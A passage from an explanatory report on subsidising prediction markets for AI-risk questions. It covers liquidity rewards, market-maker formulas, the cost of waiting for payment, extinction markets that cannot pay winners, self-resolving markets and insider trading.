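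The choice of formula also affects how deep the market is at each price. Chen and Pennock prove that, for a given cap on losses, no market maker can be deeper than another at every price. They compare the LMSR with a market maker based on logarithmic utility. If both start at 50 cents with a $10,000 cap, moving the price from 50 to 51 cents takes 577 contracts with the LMSR and 400 with the alternative. Moving it from 5 to 6 cents takes 2,783 contracts with the LMSR and 4,240 with the alternative. The alternative's extra depth at low prices seems useful for questions about unlikely disasters, but it also means paying more to traders who sell YES as the deadline nears and the price drifts towards zero.

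### Paying other people to keep offers open

Kalshi and Polymarket now use order books, so a sponsor can't simply use the LMSR there. *Optimal Market Making in Prediction Markets* (2026) stresses how different order books are from the LMSR. The people posting offers want to make a profit, and they can revise or cancel their offers when news arrives. This avoids giving the subsidy to whoever reads the news first, but the liquidity may disappear just when the public most wants a price.

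On Polymarket a sponsor can pay these people through sponsored rewards. It deposits, say, $1,000, sets a limit of $100 a day, and the money lasts ten days, in the example that TradeInformer uses. Polymarket's *Liquidity Rewards* explains how traders earn a share. Once a minute, at a random moment, the exchange records all open orders and gives each one a score of

size × [(v − s)/v]²,

where s is the order's distance from the midpoint and v is the largest distance that qualifies. If v is 3 cents, an order 1 cent from the midpoint scores four times as much as an equally large one 2 cents away. Doubling the size only doubles the score.

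The exchange totals each trader's scores separately for each side of the market. Orders to buy YES or sell NO are on one side, and orders to sell YES or buy NO are on the other. When the midpoint is between 10 and 90 cents, the trader's score is the lower total or a third of the higher one, whichever is greater. The trader's share of all traders' scores, over up to 1,440 samples a day, determines their share of that day's money.

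Polymarket gives an example with a midpoint of 50 cents and v at 3 cents. On the first side, a trader has 100 contracts at a distance of 1 cent, 200 at 2 cents and another 100 at 1 cent:

(2/3)² × 100 + (1/3)² × 200 + (2/3)² × 100 = 111.1.

On the second side there are 100 contracts at 1.5 cents, 100 at 2 cents and 200 at half a cent:

(1.5/3)² × 100 + (1/3)² × 100 + (2.5/3)² × 200 = 175.0.

The lower total is 111.1, and a third of the higher one is only 58.3, so the trader scores 111.1 for that minute. Improving the second side would earn nothing more. (The labels on two of the second group's orders would put them on the first side under Polymarket's own formula. The sums above follow its arithmetic.)

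Below 10 cents and above 90, the one-third allowance disappears, and a trader with orders on only one side scores zero. Most questions about catastrophes, including the sample question, fall in this range. Someone who would sell YES at 6 cents but thinks 4 cents is too much to pay for it gets no reward. The rule presumably exists because bids of a few cents cost so little that people could otherwise collect rewards for them while nobody offered to sell. But it also denies rewards to sceptics, who are the most natural sellers of a contract on a disaster.

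Traders who do qualify face lopsided risks. On the sample question, a trader might bid 4 cents for one YES contract and offer to sell one at 6 cents, which is equivalent to bidding 94 cents for NO. The two orders tie up 98 cents. If other traders take both, the trader makes 2 cents. If they take only the sell offer and the attack then happens, the trader loses 94 cents.

The distance limit is also loose at such low prices. With v at 3 cents, orders at 3 and 7 cents still earn something, and a range of 3% to 7% isn't much help to a bank whose decision depends on the probability. Each market has its own limit and minimum order size, so before depositing anything, a sponsor should look them up and ask the exchange for a tighter limit.

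How much depth a reward buys depends on the return traders want on their money. Suppose they want 15% a year (an invented figure) to cover interest, sudden losses and their time. The $30 a day in the 2025 proposal comes to $10,950 a year, which would support $73,000 of orders, or about 74,000 contracts on each side at 4 and 6 cents. Buying every contract on sale at 6 cents would then cost about $4,500, whereas an LMSR with b at $10,000 lets a trader push the price from 5 to 6 cents for $106. Rewards are good value if the aim is depth near the current price. But they would cost about $55,000 over five years, none of which comes back, and the depth estimate assumes that nobody cancels their orders.

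### What $70,000 of rewards did

The largest known test came in February 2026, with the accidental $70,000 for the market on Jesus Christ's return. The pool was to pay out over two days, at $35,634 a day, according to The Defiant, when $500 a day was a generous reward. Telonex's *How Sponsored Liquidity Rewards Rewired Polymarket's Jesus Market* compares the order book in the week before the money arrived with the three days after it. (Telonex sells this kind of data.)

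| Measure | After the rewards |
|---|---|
| Contracts on offer at the best price | 23.5 times as many |
| Depth over the best 25 prices | 15.0 times as much |
| Cost of raising the price by 1 cent | 7.8 times as high |
| Cost of lowering the price by 1 cent | 12.7 times as high |
| Times when a $100,000 purchase of YES was possible | 100%, up from 4.3% |
| Traders whose offers others took, per day | 639, up from 302 |
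| Share of volume going to the five largest of them | 36.9%, down from 56.5% |

The order book filled up within minutes late on 17 February, so the rewards almost certainly caused the change. The spread didn't change because it was already at its minimum of about a tenth of a cent. Trades moved the price as much as before over the first five seconds but less than a fifth as much over a minute, because traders now replaced the offers that others had taken. The best offers returned to full size within 30 seconds after 27.3% of large trades before the rewards and 49.9% afterwards.

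The Defiant reported that users complained of receiving less than the size of the pool implied, and it suspected that Polymarket had switched the rewards off. If so, traders provided depth in expectation of money they only partly received, and they may ask for more next time. Sponsors couldn't cancel at launch, as van Haaster warned in *Polymarket Opens the Pipes*, but Polymarket has since let them.

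The deeper market also drew in newcomers, who did less well. Among accounts that first traded on 18 February, 56.6% were in profit and the median gain was $7.52, compared with 65.6% and $30.10 for those active before the rewards. The newcomers had had only two or three days to make money, so the gap is weak evidence for Telonex's view that they were less sophisticated. A sponsor might even welcome less skilled traders, because better-informed traders need people they can profit from trading against.

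None of these measures concerns accuracy, and this market could hardly have become more accurate, because no new evidence on the question was arriving. YES traded at around 3 to 4 cents during the period, although accounts betting on NO outnumbered those betting on YES by more than five to one. Few readers would put the chance of the Second Coming within a year as high as 3%. The price stayed that high partly because a trader betting on NO has to tie up 96 or 97 cents for months to earn 3 or 4. A price of 5 cents on a cyberattack could be too high for the same reason, however much a sponsor pays for depth.

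The result may not carry over to a small market on AI risk either. The Jesus market already had thousands of traders and plenty of publicity, and its sponsor was offering more than a thousand times the $30 a day proposed for AI questions. Its volume is also uncertain, since The Defiant reported more than $29 million in a single day, while Telonex counted about $11.5 million over the market's whole life up to then. They probably define volume differently, because a 3-cent contract can count as 3 cents or as a dollar. A sponsor who promises its board "more volume" should say which definition it is using.

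Sponsors may want depth so they can profit from their own trades. In an example from The Defiant, a trader who has bought cheaply in a neglected market pays for rewards, waits for other traders to bring the price up to a fair level, and sells to them. This isn't necessarily harmful, because the price becomes more accurate. But people who post offers in a newly sponsored market can't tell whether the sponsor wants a forecast or already knows the answer.

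### Other ways to spend the money

A sponsor could make its own offers by a simple rule. On the sample question, it might always bid for 1,000 YES contracts and offer another 1,000 for sale, starting at 4 and 6 cents. When someone takes a share of either offer, both prices move by the same share of the 2-cent gap. If a trader buys 400 contracts, for example, the prices rise to 4.8 and 6.8 cents. The sponsor makes money when some traders buy and others sell. It can lose at most about $22,600 if the answer is YES and $60 if it is NO.

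The advantage is that traders can see exactly how to beat the sponsor, which draws them to an empty market. A more sophisticated program would lose less but give an expert less reason to trade. The drawback of this rule is that it spreads the contracts evenly over all prices from 0 to 100 cents, so it takes only 500 contracts to move the sponsor's midpoint from 5 to 6 cents. The same move takes 1,929 contracts in an LMSR with b at $10,000, though its worst loss is about a third larger.

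The sponsor can reproduce the LMSR's pattern on an order book by posting orders in advance. With b at $10,000, it would offer 1,929 YES contracts between 5 and 6 cents, 1,648 between 6 and 7, 1,443 between 7 and 8, and so on, with bids on the same pattern below 5 cents. These orders tie up about $30,400 in total. Each time a trader takes an offer, the program must post a bid in its place. On Polymarket, the offers nearest the midpoint would also qualify for rewards if they met the size requirement.

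A sponsor can also accept traders' offers instead of posting its own. Once a day, at a random time, it buys 1,000 YES contracts at the best selling price and sells 1,000 at the best buying price. If those prices are 6 and 4 cents, the sponsor loses $20 to the traders who posted the offers and ends up with no position on the attack. If traders compete for these trades and narrow the gap to 5.2 and 4.8 cents, the daily cost falls to $4, so the sponsor pays less as the market improves. The sponsor should trade only when the spread is below a stated limit, or a single trader can post a very wide spread and profit from the sponsor's daily trades. A sponsor that only buys, or only sells, will push the price away from what traders believe.

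Paying people to trade is riskier, because trades are easy to fake. Suppose a sponsor pays half a cent for every contract that changes hands. Someone with two accounts can sell 10,000 contracts from one to the other at 5 cents, collect $50, then sell them back and collect another $50. This practice, called wash trading, inflates the published volume without putting the trader's money at risk or revealing what they believe. A one-time bonus for each person whose identity the exchange has checked limits the damage, but it attracts people who want the bonus and have no opinion about cyberattacks. Standing offers are harder to fake, because any stranger can accept them while they are open, but a sponsor who rewards them can still end up paying someone who posts offers all year in a market where nobody trades.

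Removing fees is often a better use of the first few thousand dollars. A fee of 1 cent per contract would take half the expected profit of the specialist who thinks the probability is 8% and buys at 6 cents. Traders also notice a fee on every trade, while many will never read how a subsidy works. The sponsor could offer to cover the fees on its market, which costs little as long as few people trade. It should not do this while also paying people to trade, because fees are one of the few things that make wash trading expensive.

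The choice among these depends first on what the market lacks. If nobody is offering to trade, the ladder or the postcard rule provides offers from the first day, and the sponsor gets much of the money back if traders add no new information. If the market already has traders but large orders move the price too far, rewards will probably buy more depth per dollar. The table uses the sample question, with b set to $10,000 for the LMSR.

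| Method | What it buys | Worst loss | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMSR | A price that anyone can trade against at any time | $29,957 if YES, $513 if NO | Most of the money goes to the fastest reader of the news |
| Simple market maker | The same, by a rule that traders understand at once | About $22,600 if YES, $60 if NO | Little depth near 5 cents |
| Sponsored rewards | Depth close to the midpoint | The whole deposit, or $10,950 a year at $30 a day | Traders cancel their offers when news breaks |
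| Taking offers | Competition to post the best prices | $7,300 a year at $20 a day | One trader posts a wide spread and collects the difference |
| Paying for trades | Activity | The whole bonus budget | Wash trading |
| Removing fees | More profit for people with small disagreements | The fees on every trade | Nobody comes, because there is still nobody to trade with |

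## Handling distant dates and catastrophes in which winners cannot collect

A trader who pays 95 cents for a NO contract on the sample question gets $1 in 2032 if no attack comes. In an account paying 4% a year, the same 95 cents would grow to about $1.16 by then. Narrower spreads and more depth don't fix this problem, so a sponsor can fill the order book and still leave sceptics with no reason to trade.

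### What five years of waiting costs

At 4% a year, $1 grows to 1.04⁵ = $1.217 in five years, so a dollar due in 2032 is worth 1/1.217 = 82.2 cents today. Someone who is certain that no attack will come should therefore pay at most 82.2 cents for a NO contract that they plan to hold to the end. YES and NO prices add up to $1, so this person won't bet against the attack while YES costs less than 17.8 cents. (The draft rules allow six more months for findings to appear, which raises the figure to 19.4 cents.)

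A trader who thinks the chance is 5% needs an even higher price to bet against the attack. To them NO is worth 0.95 × 82.2 = 78.1 cents, so they will buy it only if YES costs more than 21.9 cents. They will buy YES only if it costs less than 0.05 × 82.2 = 4.1 cents. Between those prices they leave their money in the bank, so the price could stay at 15 cents even if every trader agreed that the chance was 5%.

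Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, give the general rule for traders who care only about expected profit. If $1 kept elsewhere grows to b dollars by the time the contract pays, a trader with belief q stays out of the market at price p whenever

1 − (1 − p)b < q < pb.

With p at 5 cents and b at 1.217, the lower limit is below zero and the upper limit is 6.1%. Everyone who puts the chance of the attack below 6.1% stays out of the market, including all the sceptics.

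A subsidised market maker such as the LMSR will still quote 5 cents, because the sponsor isn't asking for a return. But the price moves up more easily than down. Someone who thinks the probability is 10% will buy YES at 5 cents and raise the price. If they are mistaken, a sceptic has no reason to push the price back down until it is close to 20 cents.

The exception is a trader who can sell early. Suppose YES costs 15 cents and a trader expects it to fall to 12 within six months. NO would rise from 85 to 88 cents, a gain of 3.5%, while the bank pays about 2%. But the trader needs a buyer at 88 cents. With four and a half years left, that buyer would earn less than bank interest by holding to the end, so they must also expect to sell early at a higher price. A NO contract bought at 95 cents and held to the end returns at least 4% a year only if about 16 months or less remain, even for a buyer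 certain of winning.

### What real markets show

The problem is worse for sceptics because they put up most of the money. Antweiler calls this the money-at-risk asymmetry in *Long-Term Prediction Markets*. If the sample question trades at 5 cents and is worth 7, buyers of YES stake 5 cents and can expect to gain 2, a return of 40%. If it is worth 3, buyers of NO stake 95 cents and can expect to gain 2, a return of 2.1%, which is less than a bank would pay them in a year. The market therefore overprices unlikely events and underprices likely ones. Antweiler proposes that the exchange invest each trader's stake in a portfolio that suits their attitude to risk.

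Page and Clemen looked for this bias in 512,612 transactions from 1,787 markets on Intrade, a now-closed exchange. Contracts priced at 20 cents paid out 15.3% of the time, and those priced at 80 cents, 87.4% of the time. The gap was wider in political markets, where 20-cent contracts paid out only 10.9% of the time. The bias was stronger in prices recorded more than 100 days before the contract ended, as the theory predicts.

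The theory fits poorly at extreme prices, however. If everyone discounted the future at the same rate, no price could fall below 1 − 1/b, which is the 17.8 cents above. But Intrade prices did get close to zero, and those prices were nearly accurate. Page and Clemen suggest that the last traders left at such prices may be unusually patient, may enjoy gambling, or may want to send a message through the price. So ordinary investors leave at 17.8 cents, and below that the price depends on the traders who remain. None of the Intrade markets lasted two years, so they can't show what happens over five.

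Newer evidence comes from Polymarket, where the long wait helped to keep the price of a contract on the Second Coming at 3 to 4 cents. In *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, Gebele and Matthes (2026) estimated the return traders require for such waits, using contracts in which one side had stayed at 90 cents or above for at least a week. The estimates averaged between 3.1% and 6.9% a year, depending on how they fitted the line through the highest prices. Correcting for this return removed 48% to 88% of the tendency for favourites to look more underpriced the further away their settlement was.

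The correction matters a lot for unlikely events. Suppose a contract with a year to run has YES at 5 cents and NO at 95. If traders require a 3.1% return for waiting, NO would cost 97.9 cents without that discount, and the implied chance of the event is 2.1%. If they require 4.4%, the middle estimate, the chance is 0.9%. At 6.9%, the corrected NO price is above $1, which leaves no chance of the event. Gebele and Matthes also left out markets in which a favourite later collapsed, which probably makes favourites look more underpriced than they were.

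Le's *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), a larger study of shorter waits, used 292 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket and found that prices more than a month from settlement were, on average, too close to 50%. By Le's formula, the average correction turns a price of 5 cents into a probability of 2.0%. The study's longest category groups together all waits of a month or more. Entertainment contracts in that category showed no such bias, so the cost of waiting can't be the whole explanation.

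### A test with simulated traders

To isolate the effect of waiting, Maresca ran 400 small markets, each with ten traders that were all copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Each trader had $10,000 and instructions to accept either a medium or a high level of risk. The true chance of the event was 5% or 95%. Each trader received the results of 200 random draws made with that probability, traded for ten rounds, and could then put its remaining cash into a safe investment or a riskier one resembling shares. The event was either four days or two years away, and contracts either paid interest at the safe rate or paid none.

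| | Four days, no interest | Two years, no interest | Two years, with interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error of the final price | 2.0 points | 2.8 points | 2.1 points |
| Share of wealth in contracts at the end | 74.9% | 16.9% | 61.6% |
| Final gap between buying and selling prices | 1.3 cents | 2.7 cents | 2.3 cents |

The longer wait added 0.72 percentage points to the error, and interest removed about 83% of that increase. Maresca had expected a much larger effect. An extended version of Antweiler's model predicted that a contract on an event with a true probability of 5% would trade at about 11.5 cents, a bias of about six points.

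The accuracy result depends on using the price of the last trade. With the midpoint between the best buy and sell offers instead, the extra error in the final round falls to 0.40 points and is no longer statistically significant. The effect on participation is far too large to be due to chance.

It is harder to say whether people would behave the same way. Maresca dropped cautious traders after pilot runs because they rarely bought contracts, and cautious people are the hardest for a sponsor to attract. The remaining traders could be reckless. In one published transcript, a trader with "medium" risk tolerance finished with 56,257 YES contracts. At a price of 6 cents, they were worth $3,375, over a third of its wealth. It had a better than 90% chance of losing all of that, a risk few people with medium risk tolerance would take with their savings.

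The design also doesn't allow selling next month or next year. Real traders can do this, and it should reduce the bias. On the other hand, ten copies of one model with equally good information probably agree more than a real crowd would.

Maresca suggests that earlier studies may have overstated the problem because distant events are more uncertain. That uncertainty explains why long-range forecasts are vague, but not why they are biased. Even when traders know little, 20% of contracts priced at 20 cents should pay out, but on Intrade only 15.3% did. The simulation is good evidence that interest attracts money that traders would otherwise keep out of the market, but subtracting 0.72 points from a real price wouldn't reliably correct it.

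### Who pays interest now

In October 2024, Kalshi began paying 4.05% interest on cash and on positions in every market. In early December 2026 the rate was 3.50%, calculated daily on the last traded price. Only users in the United States with an average balance of at least $250 qualify. The broker Interactive Brokers was paying 3.13% on its own forecast contracts in July.

Polymarket pays 4% only on selected markets. In March 2026 its list had 13 events, none of them about AI. All were political, such as the 2028 presidential election and whether Vladimir Putin would leave office before 2027.

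The table shows how high the YES price must be to make betting against the attack and holding to the end worthwhile for someone who can earn 4% elsewhere. The last column is approximate because Kalshi can change its rate at any time.

| Years left | Certain of NO, no interest | Believes 5%, no interest | Believes 5%, 3.5% interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17.8 cents | 21.9 cents | 7.3 cents |
| 3 | 11.1 cents | 15.5 cents | 6.4 cents |
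| 2 | 7.5 cents | 12.2 cents | 5.9 cents |
| 1 | 3.8 cents | 8.7 cents | 5.5 cents |

For the sample question, the choice of exchange could matter more than the size of the subsidy. On an exchange that pays interest, sceptics start to sell at 7 cents, which is at least close to the right price. But someone who expects to earn 10% a year by investing in stocks instead will still not trade.

A sponsor could offer to pay the interest if the exchange allowed it. Each pair of YES and NO contracts ties up $1, so paying 4% on 100,000 pairs would cost $4,000 a year, compared with $10,950 for the $30 a day in rewards discussed earlier. But a trader could buy both sides for $1, get $1 back whatever happens, and collect the interest without expressing any opinion. Gebele and Matthes warn that this could also make Polymarket's other prices worse, though they don't yet see a clear effect in the data.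 A trader who can earn 4% without risk on a listed political market may want more than 4% from an unlisted one, and AI markets are unlisted.

A sponsor could make each price look much better by splitting the question by year on Polymarket, but the total error might not shrink. There would be one contract for a first attack in each year from 2027 to 2031 and one for none before 2032. In some markets of this type, Polymarket lets traders swap NO contracts on several outcomes for cash plus YES contracts on the remaining ones. Five NO contracts, one for each year, would become $4 in cash and one YES contract on "none before 2032", so traders would have to wait only for the last dollar. If that YES contract still sells for 82.2 cents when everyone is certain it will pay, the five yearly prices add up to the same 17.8 cents as before.

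### When the winners cannot spend the money

Interest can't help a trader who wins a bet on human extinction. For less complete disasters, the price depends on how many of the possible outcomes leave money with any value. Suppose there is a 10% risk of an AI catastrophe by some date. In 8 of those 10 percentage points everyone is dead or money is worthless, and in the other 2 banks and exchanges still work. (These figures are invented.)

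A trader who buys YES gets a usable dollar with probability 0.02. If the same trader keeps the purchase price p in cash, the cash is usable with probability 0.92, made up of the 2 points and the 90 in which nothing happens. Leaving interest aside, the two choices are equally good when 0.92p = 0.02, so

p = 0.02/0.92 = 2.2 cents.

The price of a contract that pays $1 if a catastrophe happens is the chance of the catastrophe given that money still has value. Suppose the total risk is 10%, made up of a 2% chance of a catastrophe after which money still has value and an 8% chance of one after which it doesn't. The price would be 0.02/0.92, or 2.2 cents. If the 8% chance rose to 28%, the total risk would rise to 30%, but the price would only rise to 0.02/0.72, or 2.8 cents. If nobody could survive the event, the contract would be worth nothing at any level of risk.

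Other changes in the value of money affect the price. People who have just lived through a catastrophe may need cash badly. If a dollar is worth three times as much to them as usual, the contract works like insurance and should cost 0.06/0.96, or about 6.3 cents. *Bets on an Extreme Future* notes that savings could become meaningless in an extreme utopia as well as after extinction. A trader who expects AI to make everyone rich has little use for a dollar won by betting on NO.

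None of this matters much for the sample question. The world economy would survive a $10 billion cyberattack, so winners could still spend their money unless the attack hit the exchange holding it.

### Doom markets and unpaid forecasts

Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets* lists a varied set of Manifold's many markets on AI catastrophe. The most active of Kendiukhov's own markets is "If AI kills everyone, how will it do it?" The leading answer was that AI gradually takes over resources, and the second was an engineered pandemic. Another of Kendiukhov's markets is about which organisation would be responsible. Somebody else has opened a market on whether an AI that wiped out humanity would resolve the relevant markets correctly.

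No winner can collect on the bet about how AI kills everyone, which is the problem already described for extinction markets. A commenter calls such markets "mana-weighted polls", after Manifold's currency, and adds that a poll may be what Kendiukhov wanted. Kendiukhov says many of them are illiquid and asks readers to trade more, but more trading wouldn't fix the problem, because winners still couldn't collect.

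People who bet against extinction can collect if they are right. A reader commenting on Sempere's proposal, *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience*, recalls bettors describing such a bet as "free internet points, if I'm wrong I'm dead". The same reader asks why anyone would put real money on extinction when they cannot win. One reason is to sell the position to someone more frightened before the end, and another is to make a public statement. Bets against extinction made for the free points lower the market price of extinction, but the long wait for payment discourages them. Bets made as public statements could move the price either way. Someone looking at the price can't tell which of these effects is strongest.

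Some of the markets on Kendiukhov's list can pay out. One is on whether there will be an international moratorium on developing the most advanced AI by the end of 2033, and others are on whether there will be a military operation to slow AI development by 2030 or 2035. Two are on whether Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that AI will kill everyone, will say he is more than 50% or more than 90% sure that this will happen within a year. The prices of these markets reflect expected human reactions to the danger, which may come late or not at all.

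Metaculus simply encourages its forecasters to give their true beliefs on extinction questions. But its scores, like money, can't reward a correct forecast of extinction. Suppose a forecaster who reports a probability q of extinction receives a score of ln(1 − q) if humanity survives, and no score otherwise because nobody is left to award it. The forecaster then gets the best score by reporting 0%, whatever they believe.

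Unpaid forecasters lose much less than traders do by acting on an honest estimate of catastrophic risk. A forecaster who reports 10% loses 0.105 points in a future with survivors, which is small over a long record. A trader who believes 10% and buys $1,000 of YES loses $1,000 in every future in which they could have spent it. Most people will probably accept the lost points, but few will accept the lost money. Unpaid forecasting therefore removes most of the reason to hide a belief by staying silent, but it also makes exaggeration easier, because someone who wants governments to act can report 40% without risking any money.

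Honest answers may still be wrong. The superforecasters and experts in McCaslin and colleagues' survey were probably all sincere, yet the superforecasters' average estimate was 0.25% and the experts' was 17%. Metaculus can check who did well on last year's questions, but the people who were right about the survey's question will not collect a reward, whatever happens.

### Paying out before the end

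Trading on earlier warning signs, as in the $100 million incident question, is the remedy that requires no new market mechanism. That question settles before 2028, and its winners can spend their money. At a 4% interest rate, someone certain of NO with a year left will sell at anything above 3.8 cents, so a price of 20 cents is well above the range where lost interest deters such traders. But somebody still has to judge how much evidence a smaller attack provides about the risk of a catastrophe, and no trader earns anything for judging this correctly.

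#### Loans

Another approach is to pay the pessimist first, so that they benefit from the bet even if they are right. In a bet described by Econlib (2017), the economist Bryan Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by 2030.

The probability Yudkowsky assigned to catastrophe is harder to infer from the bet. If savings earn a real return of r a year for 13 years, the bet is fair when the chance of survival is (1 + r)¹³/2. That is 65% if r is 2%, and 83% if r is 4%. By accepting the bet, Yudkowsky could therefore have been putting the risk above 35% or only above 17%, depending on what else he could have done with the money. Caplan saw it mainly as a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, the rate at which $100 would double in 13 years. The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how it differed from any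 other loan.

No bond would be repaid after human extinction, so if all lenders expected a 10% chance of extinction over five years, they should want about 2.1 percentage points of extra interest a year. Inflation, growth and government borrowing also move rates by that much, so a reader can't tell how much of the interest rate is due to extinction risk.

Pessimists may not want a large loan. A commenter at Econlib (2012) observes that a person who can only insure themselves up to their net worth might as well spend their savings. Borrowing more than that is ruinous if the world survives. It also worries the lender, because the borrower doesn't expect to be alive to repay. A sponsor could hold collateral against the loan, but the pessimist wants money to spend before the catastrophe and couldn't spend the collateral.

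#### Later forecasts

A contract can also settle on a later estimate of the risk. Suppose the sponsor hires a panel to estimate, in January 2028, the chance of the $10 billion attack. Each contract pays that probability in dollars, so an estimate of 5% pays 5 cents. Traders wait one year instead of five. The same design works for extinction, as long as the panel reports while people are still alive to be paid.

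The wait still distorts the price with this contract. A trader who is sure the panel will say 5% expects NO to pay 95 cents and will pay 91.3 cents for it today, which leaves YES at 8.7 cents. The sponsor can reduce this error by stretching the scale, so that YES pays $1 for a panel estimate of 20% or more and proportionally less below that. YES then pays 25 cents if the panel says 5%. The same trader will now pay 72.1 cents for NO, which leaves YES at 27.9 cents, equivalent to an estimate of 5.6%. The error falls from 3.7 percentage points to 0.6, but traders have no reason to distinguish a panel estimate of 25% from one of 60%.

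The larger weakness is that traders are predicting the panel's judgment. If they think its members will dismiss a real danger, they profit by dismissing it too. Some may lobby the members, and a trader who is better informed than the panel earns nothing until the panel learns what the trader knows. Settling on a later market price removes the panel, but traders could manipulate that price on settlement day, as they could with the repair to conditional markets.

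Waiting until the danger has passed doesn't help either. Manifold's *If humanity survives this century* depends on experts in 2100 estimating how likely survival had been from the start of 2024. Very few people have traded it. The panel's answer will be biased because the panel can exist only if humanity survives. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI is harmless and a 50% chance that it is dangerous, with an 80% chance of killing everyone. The overall risk of extinction is 40%. But AI is dangerous in only one in six of the worlds where humanity survives, so if the panel can tell which kind of world it is in, it will put the risk at 80% a sixth of the time and at 0% otherwise. Its average estimate will be 13%, and traders who understand this will price the contract accordingly.

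#### Markets that settle themselves

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a market that needs no outside judge. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts, and report a probability. After each report, the market has a fixed chance of ending. A 5% chance, for example, gives about 20 forecasters on average. The last few receive a flat fee. Everyone else is paid according to how much they improved on the forecast before theirs, with the final forecast used in place of the actual outcome.

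In the LMSR, a trader who moves the probability from 5% to 15% wins or loses depending on whether the event happens. Here, if the final forecast is r, the payment is

b[r ln(0.15/0.05) + (1 − r) ln(0.85/0.95)].

With b at $10,000, the forecaster gains $702 if the last person's forecast is 15%, gains $98 if it is 10%, and loses $507 if it is 5%. No one has to wait until 2032 or survive a catastrophe to be paid.

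The last forecaster has seen every earlier report and has some information of their own, so their forecast should be the best available substitute for the truth. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is the most profitable choice for forecasters who expect the others to be honest, provided the last forecaster comes far enough after them. If everyone repeats the first forecast, nobody improves on it and the payments are zero.

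The proof assumes that forecasters are rational and indifferent to risk, that they start from the same beliefs and know that they do, and that, given the true answer, each person's information is independent of everyone else's. AI risk fits these conditions poorly. Superforecasters and experts who are almost 17 percentage points apart on extinction don't start from the same beliefs, and most forecasters read the same evaluations and news. If you expect the last person to be a superforecaster who will say 0.25%, reporting 17% costs you money even if you have good reasons for it. The last few people also receive their fee whether or not they think hard. Srinivasan and colleagues warn that the probabilities of extreme outcomes may be hard to elicit, and they describe earlier tests of mechanisms that pay people by comparing their answers as few and mixed.

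The mechanism also works on questions whose answers can be checked, so a sponsor can test it before using it for questions about extinction. The sponsor could run it alongside the ordinary market on the $100 million incident question, pay both groups of forecasters, and compare their forecasts with what has happened by 2028. One question would prove little, but 50 questions of that size would show whether people paid to predict the last forecaster's estimate also predict real events accurately.

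## Attracting informed traders and limiting abuse

A subsidy pays whoever trades well, but most of the people who could trade well on questions about AI agents have an employer or client who would prefer that they not trade.

| Trader | What they may know | What could bring them in | What keeps them away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab employees | How unreleased models behave in tests | A gain worth risking a job for | Confidentiality duties |
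| Outside evaluators | How models from several labs compare | Very little, since their reputation rests on independence | Contracts with labs, and the look of profiting from a bad result |
| Security firms | How much of their work attackers automate | A public record of good forecasts | Promises to clients, who also pay better |
| Insurers | What large attacks cost | A way to offset claims | A market far too small to offset any |
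| Hobbyists | Whatever a close reader can find in public reports | Interest, competition and modest winnings | Long waits and better-informed opponents |

With b at $10,000, an insurer could win at most about $30,000 from the sponsor's LMSR. That is too little to be a useful hedge if a $10 billion attack would leave the insurer with $50 million of claims.

A small market therefore has to rely mainly on hobbyists and independent researchers, who need to be paid for their time. With b at $10,000, the research project described earlier costs $1,000 but earns about $204 on average. An $800 grant covers the gap far more cheaply than a larger b would. The researcher still trades with their own money, so careless work loses them money. The sponsor can also ask them to publish their reasoning after they trade.

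### Why traders fear each other

A trader who offers to deal with anyone will trade too often with people who are better informed. Economists call this adverse selection. It explains why the seller in the first section wanted 15 cents from a buyer who might have seen an unreleased model in use.

Suppose testers have just finished trying to make a new model run a cyberattack. As in the banks' example, there is a 0.2 chance that their results put the probability of the $10 billion attack at 15%, and a 0.8 chance that they put it at 2.5%. One in ten of the people trading has seen the results and trades accordingly, and the rest buy or sell at random. A buyer then turns up with probability 0.55 if the results are bad (0.1 + 0.9/2) and 0.45 if they are good. When somebody wants to buy, the average chance of an attack is

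(0.2 × 0.55 × 15% + 0.8 × 0.45 × 2.5%) / (0.2 × 0.55 + 0.8 × 0.45) = 5.4%.

Selling YES for less than 5.4 cents loses money on average, even though the public evidence supports only 5%.

| Share of traders who have seen the results | Lowest price at which selling YES breaks even | Highest price at which buying YES breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.4 cents | 4.6 cents |
| 50% | 7.9 cents | 3.5 cents |
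| 90% | 12.8 cents | 2.7 cents |

A hobbyist who puts the chance at 7% will buy in the first case and give up in the second. Each departure raises the share of informed traders among those who remain, which widens the gap and drives out more hobbyists.

An LMSR keeps selling at the prices its formula sets, even to insiders, so a tester with bad results can expect to make $702 from the sponsor. Insiders also make sponsored rewards cost more, because people who expect to lose to them will want more money for posting the same offers. PTG, a trade body for trading firms, told the American regulator that fair access to information about an event is a precondition of market quality (PTG, 2026). Its members have an interest in not losing to insiders, but a sponsor who wants them to post offers shares that interest.

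The simplest remedy is to make the information public. If an evaluator announces the date it will publish its results, and the exchange stops trading shortly before that date, nobody has to guess who has already seen the results.

### Whether insiders should trade

Astral Codex Ten defends insider trading because, although it harms other traders, it helps people who want information. Twelve hours before the announcement of the 2025 Nobel Peace Prize, a large bet on Polymarket raised the price for María Corina Machado from 4% to 73%, and she won. The trader, who made about $70,000, may have found a draft of the announcement on a non-public part of the Nobel website. The bet gave people watching the market early notice of the winner, but that notice seems to have had little practical use.

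Another trader, known as AlphaRaccoon, correctly answered 22 of 23 questions about the year's most popular Google searches and made $1 million. According to Astral Codex Ten, this has to be someone inside Google, but nobody has a good way to find out because the trading was in cryptocurrency. The people on the other side lost the $1 million, and some of them will presumably be more reluctant to trade next time.

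The danger is clearer with military secrets. Just before American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, someone bet $32,000 that he would be captured. Nobody knows whether the bettor was an official, a soldier or lucky. The bettor seems to be withdrawing the winnings through exchanges that check customers' identities, which would be odd for a guilty person. But if the bet was based on leaked information, a more accurate price would have given Maduro's guards better warning.

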